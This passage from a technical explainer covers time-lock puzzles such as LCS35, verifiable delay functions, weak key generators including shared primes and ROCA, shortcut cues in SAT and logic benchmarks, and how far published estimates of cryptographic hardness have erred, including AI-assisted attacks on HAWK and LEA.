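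1. φ = 88 × 96 = 8448.
2. 2^1,000,000 leaves remainder 1024 on division by 8448. Finding this takes about 20 squarings.
3. The answer is therefore 2^1024 modulo 8633. That takes ten squarings and gives the last number in the list above, 2583.

The maker does about 30 squarings instead of a million. With a 2,048-bit n, the last step takes about 2,048 squarings no matter how large t is. To lock a message, the maker combines it with the answer and publishes the result. The solver can recover the message only after finding the answer.

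A number as small as 8633 makes a poor puzzle because the sequence repeats every ten squarings from the fourth result onwards. Rivest and colleagues expected large random primes to almost always avoid such short cycles. The delay also starts only when someone begins computing. The three researchers thought the method was best suited to puzzles that take less than a month to solve.

### LCS35

Three years later, Rivest made a much longer puzzle, LCS35, which he meant to take about 35 years to solve. MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science (LCS) celebrated its 35th anniversary in April 1999 with a time capsule that it would open when somebody solved the puzzle. In LCS35, n had 2,048 bits and t was 79,685,186,856,218.

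Rivest's *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* gives the assumptions behind that figure. A computer running Java in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings a second and would have needed 842 years to solve the puzzle. Rivest assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, for a total increase of about 65-fold by 2034. A solver who kept moving the computation to the latest machine would then finish after roughly 35 years.

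Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, came across the puzzle in 2015, ran it on one core of a home computer, and had the answer on 15 April 2019. A team called Cryptophage started in mid-March 2019 and finished on 10 May, using an FPGA, a chip configurable for a single task.

| | Squarings per second | Time for LCS35 |
|---|---|---|
| Java program, 1999 | 3,000 | 842 years |
| Fabrot, one processor core | about 750,000 | more than three years |
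| Cryptophage, one FPGA design | about 14 million | two months |

Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, reports that Fabrot's computation took three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. Rivest's assumptions imply a speed of about 56,000 squarings a second in 2017, and Fabrot's core was about 13 times faster than that.

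Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* points out that processors never reached the 10 GHz clock rates Rivest had expected by 2012, but that their design improved greatly in other ways. Fabrot also replaced the Java code with GMP, a fast arithmetic library. Rivest had not foreseen how capable and widely available FPGAs would become. But nobody had found a way to skip any of the 80 trillion squarings, and Rivest erred only in predicting how long each one would take.

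According to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*, Fabrot told only close friends about the attempt, fearing that someone with a faster processor would finish first. Cryptophage nearly did, starting more than three years after Fabrot and finishing less than four weeks behind.

A long chain also requires reliable hardware, because one wrong squaring spoils every later result. Desnogues (2019), replying to Fabrot in the mailing list thread *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*, was surprised that no hardware fault had occurred during the computation. A solver can check for errors by working modulo c × n, where c is a small prime. The solver knows that φ(c) is c − 1, and so can use the maker's shortcut to calculate separately what the result should be modulo c.

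Rivest set a successor, CSAIL2019, with a 3,072-bit n and t = 2^56, about 900 times as many squarings. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) gives the expected time as 15 years, which would require an average of 6.6 nanoseconds per squaring. Cryptophage took 70 nanoseconds per squaring with smaller numbers. MIT also accepts solutions to shorter versions, where t is any power of two from 2^28 to 2^55.

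### Can a solver skip the squarings?

Anyone who factors n can use the maker's shortcut. Finding φ another way would be no easier than factoring, because φ reveals the factors. For 8633, p + q = n − φ + 1 = 186, and the only two numbers with sum 186 and product 8633 are 89 and 97. A time lock therefore lasts only until someone factors its modulus. Weis factored RSA-896 in ten days with 2,048 GPUs, so an 896-bit modulus could not enforce a longer delay against a solver with the same hardware.

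This also explains why nobody has proved that the squarings are unavoidable. Such a proof would rule out fast factoring and so settle P versus NP. Theorists have instead asked whether a solver who can't factor n might still find a faster way.

Katz, Loss and Xu, in *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*, considered solvers that can only multiply and invert numbers they already have, but can do any number of these operations at once. Each round at most doubles the largest exponent, so in fewer than t rounds a solver can only build a power with an exponent below 2^t. If that power is still the correct answer, two different exponents leave the same remainder, and the solver can use their difference to factor n.

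A solver can use the repeating results for 8633 to factor it. The fourth and fourteenth results are both 5105, so 2^16 and 2^16384 leave the same remainder when divided by 8633. The exponents differ by 16,368, which is 16 × 1023. Dividing 2^1023 by 8633 leaves 5608. The solver subtracts 1 and takes the greatest common divisor of 5607 and 8633, which is 89.

Rotem and Segev reached a similar conclusion in *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring* for solvers that can also add, subtract and divide but can't look at the digits of the numbers. Their result holds even if the solver prepares in advance and uses a polynomial number of processors.

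Real programs can look at the digits, which sometimes makes a problem much easier. Rotem and Segev cite a proof that computing the Jacobi symbol is as hard as factoring for their restricted solvers, yet ordinary programs compute it quickly. Katz and colleagues also showed that their own argument fails for a somewhat less restricted class of solvers. The results rule out a purely algebraic shortcut, but not one that uses how computers represent the numbers.

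### Parallel work inside each squaring

These proofs count a squaring as one step, but a squaring consists of many smaller operations. Rivest and colleagues acknowledged in 1996 that a solver might do some of them in parallel. Hardware can multiply all the pairs of digits at once. Carrying is then the slowest part, because a carry can travel the whole length of the number.

Erdinç Öztürk's design, as Jane Street explains it, splits a 1,024-bit number into 64 words and gives each a spare bit, so a carry only has to reach the neighbouring word. Tables of precalculated remainders replace the division by n. In a 2019 competition, entrants cut the time for one 1,024-bit squaring from 50 nanoseconds to 28.6, according to Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019), and a later entry reached 25.2.

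Nobody knows how much faster squaring hardware can get. Wesolowski and Williams (2020) proved in *Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring* that any circuit of two-input logic gates that squares 2,048-bit numbers modulo n must contain a chain of at least 12 gates. If each gate took 10 picoseconds, 12 would take 0.12 nanoseconds, almost 600 times less than Cryptophage's 70 nanoseconds. The proof therefore does not rule out much faster hardware.

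A solver may also save time by combining several squarings. Bernstein and Sorenson (2007), in *Modular exponentiation via the explicit Chinese remainder theorem*, represent a number by its remainders on division by many small primes, so that separate processors can work on different remainders. For some models of hardware, this is faster than doing a long series of squarings one at a time. Bernstein (2019) expected the real speedup to grow with the logarithm of the amount of hardware. If so, each doubling of the hardware adds the same amount to the speed, whereas in a hash search it doubles the speed.

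### Chains of hashes

A maker can also build a delay by hashing a value, hashing the result, and so on. Theorists can prove that if the hash function is a random oracle, nobody can reach the end of the chain without doing the hashes in order. The Apple M4 processor that tries 2^40 separate inputs in 6.5 hours would need about 65 hours for a chain of 2^40 hashes, because only one of its ten cores could work at a time.

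But a chain of hashes has no trapdoor, so the maker must do as many hashes as the solver, though the maker can do them in parallel. Each of 1,000 machines starts a chain from its own random value and runs it for a day. The maker then publishes the first starting value and encrypts each of the others, using the end of the previous chain as the key. The solver has to work through the chains in order, which takes 1,000 days on a similar machine. This may suit someone who wants to lock a single message, but producing thousands of solved examples this way takes a lot of computation.

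### Delays that anyone can check

An outsider who doesn't know the factors of n has no quick way to check a time-lock puzzle answer that comes without a proof. MIT therefore asks anyone who solves a shorter version of CSAIL2019 to submit an argument that the result is correct. A *verifiable delay function* adds a short proof to the output of a slow calculation, so that anyone can check the output quickly.

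Pietrzak (2019) constructed one from the 1996 puzzle. To show that squaring x t times gives y, the solver also publishes the halfway value m. The checker must now verify that x leads to m in t/2 squarings and that m leads to y in t/2. Hashing these values gives a random number r, which merges the two claims into the single claim that x^r × m leads to m^r × y in t/2 squarings. If either original claim is false, the merged one is almost certainly false too. Starting from t = 2^40, 40 rounds of halving leave the checker one squaring to do. The proof is 40 numbers of 2,048 bits each, or about 10 kilobytes in total.

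Blockchain developers want verifiable delay functions (VDFs) for generating random numbers. In Ethereum, 32 participants take turns contributing to a random value, and the last could try several contributions and submit the most favourable. If the function took long enough to compute, the last participant could not see the outcomes in time to choose. Supranational's *About VDFs* suggests that an attacker should be at most about ten times faster than the public.

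Here nobody can be allowed to know the factors of n, because anyone who knew them could skip the delay. Generating n jointly without anyone learning its factors has proved difficult and error-prone, so some designers chose functions that need no secret. MinRoot, which Ethereum planned to use, repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a public prime of about 255 bits. Checking a fifth root takes three multiplications, while the usual way of finding one takes about 254 squarings in a row. MinRoot's designers claimed that nobody could compute it more than twice as fast as this method, even with 2^128 processors.

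Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions*, found faster methods for MinRoot and two similar proposals, Sloth++ and Veedo. The fifth root of a product is the product of the fifth roots, which allows the following attack:

1. Multiply the input by r⁵ for many random values of r, all at the same time.
2. Look for a smooth result, with only small prime factors.
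3. Look up the fifth roots of those primes in a table and multiply them together.
4. Divide by r.

Biryukov and colleagues estimate that one version needs 2^54.5 processors and makes each root 42 times faster, while another needs 2^25 processors, about 34 million, and makes it 3.7 times faster. They leave out the time that processors need to communicate, and are unsure whether anyone could build such a machine. The developers put their plans on hold anyway, after a company had already designed a chip for MinRoot.

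Repeated squaring also preserves products, so reusing a modulus can let a solver skip the squaring. Someone who has solved the puzzles starting from 2 and 3, with the same n and t, can solve the one starting from 6 with a single multiplication. A generator should therefore draw new primes for every puzzle.

### Telling long chains from wide searches

| | Planted hash search | Chain of hashes | Repeated squaring |
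|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's work per solved example | One hash | As much as the solver's | About 2,100 squarings for a puzzle the size of LCS35 |
| Gain from 1,000 machines on one puzzle | Up to 1,000 times faster | Almost none | Small |
| Role of luck | Large | None | None |
| Quick check for outsiders | Yes | Only with an added proof | Only with an added proof |

Of the three, only repeated squaring lets the maker find the answer with little computation while preventing the solver from going much faster by adding machines. With 1,000 machines, a solver can finish 1,000 time-lock puzzles in the time that one takes, but can't finish any of them much sooner.

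A tester can compare solving times on hash puzzles and time-lock puzzles to tell what kind of resources a solver has. Suppose a batch of planted hash puzzles and a time-lock puzzle would each take an hour on one machine. A solver that returns the hash answers in four seconds and the time-lock answer after an hour probably has about 1,000 ordinary machines and no shortcut for the squarings.

Finishing on time shows little ingenuity, because the method is public and consists of repeating one operation accurately. An early answer would be more informative. A solver who returned the result of 2^40 squarings modulo a new 2,048-bit number within a minute would have had 0.05 nanoseconds per squaring, less than a thousandth of the time Cryptophage needed. Unless the factors had leaked, the solver would almost certainly have found a way to factor the number or avoid most of the squarings.

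## How do generators give answers away?

A solver that answers implausibly fast may have found a better method, or the generator may have given the answer away. Answers can leak through weak random numbers, differences in how a generator makes "yes" and "no" instances, and reused material. A solver may also satisfy the checker without solving the problem.

### Keys that share a prime

Suppose one device draws the primes 89 and 97 and publishes their product, 8633, while another draws 89 and 101 and publishes 8989. A solver who has both numbers can find the shared prime by computing their greatest common divisor, without factoring either one. Subtracting 8633 from 8989 leaves 356, dividing 8633 by 356 leaves a remainder of 89, and 89 divides 356 exactly. The same calculation takes about 15 microseconds for two 1,024-bit products.

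In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues tried this on 11.2 million different RSA keys, most of them from a scan of servers across the internet. Testing every pair separately would have taken 30 years. They instead multiplied all the keys together and compared each key with the product of the others, which took 5.5 hours on one processor core. They found 2,314 shared primes, which broke 16,717 keys in use on about 66,500 servers.

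Most of these keys came from routers, firewalls and similar devices, which often create a key when first switched on and may not yet have collected any unpredictable data. Heninger and colleagues set up a Linux computer to resemble such a device and started it 1,000 times. The system's random numbers were entirely predictable at the point when the program that makes keys would normally run.

Two devices with identical random numbers should produce identical keys, which would not reveal the primes. But the widely used OpenSSL software also mixes in the current time in seconds while it searches for primes. If the clock ticks over after they find the first prime, the two devices can end up with the same first prime and different second ones. One line of IBM management cards was worse. All 576 devices in the scan had keys built from just nine primes, which allow only 36 products.

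Hastings, Fried and Heninger report in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* that the Linux developers later fixed the start-up problem. But *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* reports at least 435,000 vulnerable certificates, or one in 172 of those collected from the internet. Failures look much rarer on phones. *DROIDCCT* (2026) found 94 weak keys among 505 million RSA keys from Android devices.

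A benchmark can fail for the same reason. If its generator starts from a 32-bit seed, it can produce at most 4.3 billion different instances, however long the primes are. A solver with a copy of the generator can run it on every seed and look for a match. If each instance takes a millisecond to make, 1,000 cores would finish in about 72 minutes.

### Primes built from a formula

Good random numbers don't help if the generator uses too few of them. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, described such a flaw, now known as ROCA, in a code library for security chips made by Infineon. The library built every prime in the form

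p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes, and k and a are random.

A smaller M, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, shows the problem. A prime above 7 can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. Multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power, so the product of two such primes also leaves one of these 12 remainders. For example, 227 and 257 fit the formula, and their product, 58,339, leaves 169. The number 8,633 leaves 23, so its primes can't both have come from this formula.

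For 512-bit keys, M is the product of the first 39 primes. The test takes microseconds, and a random key has about one chance in 2^154 of passing it, so anyone can recognize an affected key. Each 256-bit prime in such a key contains only 99 bits of randomness, 37 from k and 62 from a.

To factor an affected key, Nemec and colleagues used a method by Don Coppersmith that recovers a whole prime from about half the information in it. The correct value of *a* gives the prime's remainder modulo *M*, which is more than the method needs. They therefore replaced *M* with one of its divisors, chosen to leave just enough information and far fewer values of *a* to try. They estimated that factoring a 1,024-bit key would take at most 97 days on one processor core, and a 2,048-bit key at most 141 years, or about $40,000 of rented computing time.

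Key length is also a poor guide to how hard these keys are to factor. Because the library changed M at certain lengths, a 1,280-bit key is harder to factor this way than a 2,048-bit one.

Dark Reading's *Factorization Bug Exposes Millions of Crypto Keys to ROCA Exploit* reported that at least 760,000 keys were confirmed vulnerable and that the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. Nemec and colleagues estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. In Estonia, they checked the keys of about a tenth of the population and found that more than half of the regular identity cards were vulnerable.

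### Cues that separate "yes" from "no"

Some tests require only deciding whether a formula has a solution, so they also need formulas without one, which planting can't supply. A maker can get these by drawing random formulas and labeling them with a solver, but this soon becomes slow as the formulas grow. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) measured the time needed to produce a pair of 3-SAT formulas, one with a solution and one without. With 250 variables, using a solver took four seconds, while constructing both formulas directly took nine milliseconds.

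The satisfiable formulas have planted solutions. Each unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula includes all eight possible clauses on three of its variables, which together rule out every way to set those variables. The other clauses match an existing benchmark in how many true literals they contain. But a program can recognize the unsatisfiable formulas without searching for a solution, by checking whether eight clauses use the same three variables.

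Gal and colleagues train on the formulas but test on a separate benchmark, so this cue can't inflate their test scores. It could still teach a model the wrong skill. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained a neural network on data where every unsatisfiable formula contained a small contradiction. The network learned to detect these contradictions instead of searching for solutions.

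For their main experiment, Selsam and colleagues made matched pairs of formulas. They added random clauses to a formula until a solver found that it had no solution, then copied it with one literal in the last clause negated. Any assignment that satisfied all the earlier clauses must have violated the last one, so negating any literal in that clause makes the assignment a solution. The two formulas have the same length, number of clauses and variables in the same places. A standard sequence-reading network could not get above 50% accuracy even on its training examples, while a network designed for formulas reached 85% on new ones.

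Cues can also arise when a single procedure makes both kinds of instance. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) generated puzzles with facts and rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and asked whether a given statement follows. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so the answer is more often "yes" in puzzles with more rules. With 38 rules, half the answers were "yes", and with 80 rules, 92.7% were.

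They trained BERT, an early language model, on these puzzles and on a version with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers for each number of rules up to 80. The table gives its accuracy on puzzles that take six steps of reasoning.

| Training puzzles | Original test puzzles | Test puzzles with balanced rule counts | Puzzles from a different generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
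| Balanced rule counts | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

Balancing the test puzzles lowered the original model's score by seven points, so it had been relying on the number of rules. Its drop to 57.3% on the other generator's puzzles suggests that it also relied on other cues. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand and got a version that solved every puzzle, so the size of the network doesn't explain these results.

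Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, added near-identical puzzles with opposite answers to data from the same generator. The answer's correlation with the number of rules fell from 0.277 to 0.019, and its correlation with the number of times the queried statement appears fell from 0.431 to 0.078. When a model answered directly, the added puzzles raised its accuracy on the second generator by seven to nine points if it was also trained on worked solutions. Without that training, the gain was clear in only one of four test settings.

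Correct labels from a solver don't remove such cues either. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), Hazra, Venturato and colleagues used a solver to label 60,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 1 to 11 clauses per variable. Far from the threshold at 4.27, counting clauses and variables is enough to predict most labels. Two-thirds of the formulas were satisfiable, so always answering "yes" would score 67%. Hazra and colleagues avoid being misled by these cues because they report accuracy at each density and also ask models for the solutions themselves.

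### Reused instances and templates

Publishing the seed of a planted generator also reveals the answers, because anyone can rerun the generator. The SVP Challenge for lattices can publish its seeds safely because its generator never computes a short vector.

Fixed instances become useless as tests once someone publishes the answers. A model that gives the factors of RSA-250 may have read them. Device makers created a similar problem by building the same key into every unit of a product. Heninger and colleagues found about 670,000 web servers still using default keys, and public databases already listed the secret keys for thousands of versions of device software.

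Generated benchmarks can also be contaminated if the maker releases one fixed set, because the questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,100 published logic puzzles made from formulas, but the process is automatic, so a tester can generate new ones.

New instances may still reuse the wording of earlier ones. Of 15 earlier logic benchmarks that Wei and colleagues compared, six rely on fixed templates, so a model that has learned the template can turn each sentence into a clause without much reading. When Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues replaced template sentences with short stories written by a language model, accuracy fell by about 25 points (*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, 2026). They attribute the fall mainly to the difficulty of extracting clauses from a story, so it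 doesn't prove that the models had memorized templates.

### An audit

A researcher can look for these shortcuts before using a generator:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell planted instances from unplanted ones and, if the test has "yes" and "no" answers, to predict the answer.
2. Run cheap attacks that exploit known weaknesses.
3. Rename the variables, shuffle the instance and see whether scores change.
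4. Generate new instances from secret seeds and compare scores with those on the old ones.
5. Pair each instance with one of the same size made in a different way, and compare how long several solvers take on each.

The classifier in step 1 needs to be simple, because it should succeed only if the answer is visible without solving the problem. One option is to hide part of each question. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports this test on questions about whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A classifier given only the second sentence scored 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

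For example, a simplified version of the generator by Gal and colleagues makes 3-SAT formulas with 200 variables and 852 clauses. The satisfiable formulas use naive planting. The unsatisfiable ones contain the eight contradictory clauses and 844 naively planted ones.

Every formula has 852 clauses, so a classifier can't use the total to tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. It can instead use the number of clauses that share the same three variables. Only about six in 100,000 satisfiable formulas have three or more such clauses by chance, while every unsatisfiable formula has at least eight. This count alone predicts the answer almost perfectly.

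To compare planted formulas with random ones, the researcher subtracts each variable's negated appearances from its non-negated ones, squares each difference and adds up the squares. The total averages 2,556 for random formulas, with a standard deviation of about 255. The 4/7 bias of naive planting raises the average by about 670. A cut-off halfway between the two averages classifies about 88% of formulas correctly.

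With 1,000 test formulas, half of each kind, a classifier that guesses will usually score within about three points of 50%, so both results are far beyond chance. But about five of every 100 useless cues can be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level, so researchers should confirm any weak cue on new formulas.

**Fast attacks.** A search for the eight clauses identifies every unsatisfiable formula in a fraction of a second. For the satisfiable ones, the researcher can start a local search with each variable set to its more frequent value. Semiprimes need different attacks. *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (2025) describes a suitable set for RSA keys: checking for divisors shared between keys, dividing by the first million primes, running Fermat's method and the ROCA test, and checking a list of keys generated by a faulty version of the Debian operating system.

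The published procedure writes the eight contradictory clauses first, so a classifier could read just the first two clauses and answer "unsatisfiable" if they have the same three variables. Shuffling the clauses defeats this classifier but not the one that counts repeated sets of variables. When the solver is a language model, a change in score after shuffling is harder to interpret, because clause order can affect the score without revealing the answer. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that order affected scores on all four of their families of formulas, and that shuffling made the problems in one family easier.

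**New seeds.** Both classifiers do equally well on formulas generated from new seeds, which shows that the fault is in the generator. If a language model did worse on new formulas than on published ones, it had probably seen some of the answers. Testing with new seeds can't expose a shortcut that the generator puts into every instance. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same point about holding back part of a dataset for testing, and recommends also testing on data from another source.

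The researcher compares solving times for each unsatisfiable formula and a random unsatisfiable one of the same size. A systematic solver that starts with the three special variables can finish after four branches, because setting two of them leaves no possible value for the third. The random formula requires a much longer search. A large gap in solving time can reveal a shortcut that the researcher hasn't thought of. The test should include both local search and systematic solvers, because formulas tuned to defeat ProbSAT, a local search solver, were easy for Glucose, a systematic one.

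The researcher could replace this generator's output with the matched pairs of Selsam and colleagues, which *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) still recommends for training networks to predict satisfiability. But making those pairs requires a solver, so the pairs can't be harder than the solver can handle.

For harder problems, it is better to make every formula satisfiable and ask for a solution, so there is no label to guess. On one family of satisfiable formulas with 50 clauses, Es-sebbani and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 correctly answered "satisfiable" 93% of the time but never gave a valid assignment. The researcher would also have to replace naive planting. Balanced weights remove the cue from single variables but not from pairs of literals, so the next audit needs a classifier that examines pairs.

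### What passing proves

If a generator passes, the cues the researcher tested for are absent or too weak to detect with that many instances, but other shortcuts may remain. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface patterns that separate preferred AI responses from rejected ones. In one dataset, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant, and the search could not show whether the dataset had no such signal or the patterns could not capture it.

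A researcher also cannot test every combination of cues. Of Zhang and colleagues' puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "yes". The share rose to 97.5% among those that also had a certain average rule length, and to 99.1% among those that had 58 rules as well. Only 0.9% of that last group had the answer "no", so balancing the answers without shrinking the dataset would mean generating about 56 times as many puzzles. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues together is infeasible.

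Some shortcuts don't depend on a simple cue. For example, any classifier that counts edges, triangles or other small patterns would miss Mao's planted graphs, but an algebraic test recognizes them quickly.

Formal checks also missed the ROCA flaw, which had been in the code since at least 2012. Devices containing the library held US and international security certifications. Nemec and colleagues began investigating because dividing a large collection of keys by small primes gave unevenly distributed remainders. A simple classifier could have found the same pattern years earlier, but only if someone had thought to give it those remainders.

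## How wrong have published estimates of difficulty been?

Anyone who judged the faulty Infineon keys by their length overestimated the work needed to break them by a factor of about two million (2^21, or 21 bits). Factoring a sound 1,024-bit key would take around 540,000 core-years, while factoring an affected one takes at most 97 core-days. Some published estimates have overstated difficulty by more than 80 bits, and a few forecasts have understated it by expecting progress that didn't come.

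### RSA-129

Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the public in a *Scientific American* column in August 1977. The column contained a message encrypted with a 129-digit product of two primes, now called RSA-129, and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. It also gave Ron Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take 40 quadrillion years. Rivest assumed the best factoring method known at the time and a computer that could multiply two 125-digit numbers modulo a third in one nanosecond. At that speed, 40 quadrillion years is enough time for about 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications, or 2^110.

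In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors. About 600 volunteers had lent them computers for about eight months. The work was equivalent to 5,000 years on a machine running a million instructions per second, or roughly 1.6 × 10^17 (2^57) instructions, so the 1977 estimate was too high by at least 53 bits.

The team succeeded because it used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance developed in the early 1980s. Faster hardware doesn't explain the error, because the computer Rivest imagined was faster than all the volunteers' machines combined.

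A much better estimate appeared within months. Kleinjung and colleagues date an earlier sieve by Richard Schroeppel to about 1976 and credit Schroeppel with the first analysis of such a method's running time. Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used Schroeppel's formula in their own paper on RSA in 1978. It gives the number of operations as

exp[ √(ln n × ln ln n) ]

For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 operations, or 2^59. At the paper's assumed speed of one operation per microsecond, the factoring would have taken 19,000 years. The formula's count was within about two bits of the work the volunteers needed, but this was partly luck, because one of its operations is not the same as one computer instruction. The two estimates, published less than a year apart, differed by 51 bits because they assumed different algorithms.

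### The 1,024-bit key that nobody factored

Later forecasters expected too much progress. In 2000 Richard Brent noticed that the cube root of the number of digits in the record factorization had been rising almost linearly with time. His formula gives the year of a D-digit record as 13.24 × D^(1/3) + 1928.6. For 232 digits, that is the very end of 2009, and Kleinjung's team factored the 232-digit RSA-768 that December. But the formula also gives 2014 for 270 digits, a size the public record reached only in September 2026, and 2018 for 309 digits (1,024 bits).

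The 2010 forecast by Kleinjung and colleagues for 1,024-bit numbers rested on similar reasoning. They estimated that a 768-bit number was several thousand times harder to factor than a 512-bit one, and the first 512-bit factorization was only a decade old. They estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be only about a thousand times harder than a 768-bit one, so another decade seemed more than enough time to factor one. They advised against using 1,024-bit keys beyond the next three to four years.

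The record now stands at 896 bits. By the number field sieve formula, that takes about 42 times as much work as 768 bits. The public record has therefore advanced by about 5 bits of work in nearly 17 years, while the forecast was 10 bits in ten years.

The forecast failed mainly because nobody spent enough money on factoring. The team that factored RSA-250, ten years after RSA-768 was factored, had faster processors but used less than twice as much processor time. In 2003 Shamir and Eran Tromer published a design for a $10 million machine that they calculated could do the sieving for a 1,024-bit key in less than a year, but nobody has publicly built one.

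Kleinjung and colleagues were forecasting what academics would do, whereas a security level describes what any attacker would need. A government agency may have factored 1,024-bit keys years ago without announcing it, so the lack of a published factorization is weak evidence that such keys are safe.

### Knapsacks

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a rival to RSA in 1978, based on the subset sum problem. Some lists of numbers make this problem easy. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, each number is larger than the sum of those before it, so a solver can take the largest number that fits into the total, subtract it and repeat.

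The owner of a key disguises such a list by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder modulo 31, then publishes the result, 3, 20, 26, 21. A sender encrypts the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 as 3 + 26 + 21 = 50. The owner multiplies 50 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and gets 23 modulo 31. Since 23 = 14 + 7 + 2, the owner can read the bits.

An eavesdropper seemed to need about 2^50 steps to decrypt a message encrypted with a published list of 100 numbers, using a general method that lists the possible sums from each half of the list and looks for a pair that adds up to the encrypted message. In 1982 Shamir found a polynomial-time method that exploits the way the owner disguised an easy list to make the published one. It finds a multiplier and modulus that make the published list easy again, though not necessarily the ones the owner used.

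Merkle then offered $1,000 for an attack on a version that repeats the disguise several times. In 1984 Ernest Brickell broke a system with 100 numbers and 40 layers of disguise in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. The general subset sum problem is as hard as any in NP in the worst case, but Merkle and Hellman used only special lists.

### Rainbow and SIKE

NIST began its contest for encryption and signatures that resist quantum computers in 2016. Two well-regarded entries failed in 2022. Breaking the smallest version of each was meant to be as hard as finding a 128-bit key by trial and error.

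Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005. A signature is a solution to a published system of quadratic equations, which the signer can solve because the equations have a hidden structure. Rainbow arranges this structure in layers, which makes keys and signatures smaller than in the older scheme it extends. In 2020 Ward Beullens used the layers to cut the estimated work of attacking the smallest version then under review by a factor of 2^17. In February 2022 Beullens published a better attack that recovered a secret key for that version in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

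SIKE uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding any two of them. The secret is a map from one curve to another. Two people agreeing on a key must each also publish where their secret map sends certain points. In July 2022, when the basic design was 11 years old, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the map from those extra points. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes SIKE as completely broken in an hour on a laptop.

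Nobody has found a comparable attack on either of the harder general problems, which are solving random quadratic equations and finding a map between curves without the extra points.

### HAWK and LEA

Anthropic reported two more large errors in July 2026, both found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One concerned HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that had passed two rounds of NIST review over two years. Its public key describes a simple grid of points in a disguised orientation, and the secret key undoes the disguise.

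The attack relies on an *automorphism*, a symmetry that maps a lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does for the points of a square grid. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a suitable automorphism would allow an attack on HAWK, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one. One of the model's agents rejected the idea as infeasible, but a second made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

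An attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK, from 2^64 to 2^38. The attack still takes exponential time, and larger keys remain impractical to break. But it roughly halves the effective key size, so the earlier estimates were off by more bits for larger keys, and HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security.

LEA, a cipher for small devices, encrypts data in 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. The model's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It does not work on the full 24 rounds. Anthropic had not yet worked out how much harder some keys are to recover.

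Researchers could check both attacks by choosing a random secret key and seeing whether the attack recovered it, which is a test with a planted solution. The same project found a faster attack on the cipher AES reduced to 7 of its 10 rounds, but nobody can run it because it needs 2^105 chosen messages. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that this attack was correct.

### The errors in bits

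In the table, a positive error means the problem turned out to be easier than estimated. Where only a running time is available, the conversion to operations assumes 3 billion operations per second for a processor core, ten cores for a laptop or desktop, and 100 million operations per second for the Cray-1. Operations differ from case to case, so a difference of a few bits means little.

| Case | Estimate | Outcome | Error in bits | Main cause |
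|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129, 1977 column | 2^110 | 2^57 | 53 | Better algorithm |
| RSA-129, 1978 formula | 2^59 | 2^57 | 2 | None needed |
| Knapsack, 100 numbers | 2^50 | about 2^38 | 12 | Broken scheme |
| ROCA, 1,024-bit keys | 2^75 | 2^54 | 21 | Faulty generator |
| Rainbow, smallest version | 2^128 | about 2^52 | 76 | Broken scheme |
| SIKE, smallest version | 2^128 | at most 2^47 | at least 81 | Broken scheme |
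| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 | Better algorithm, using a symmetry |
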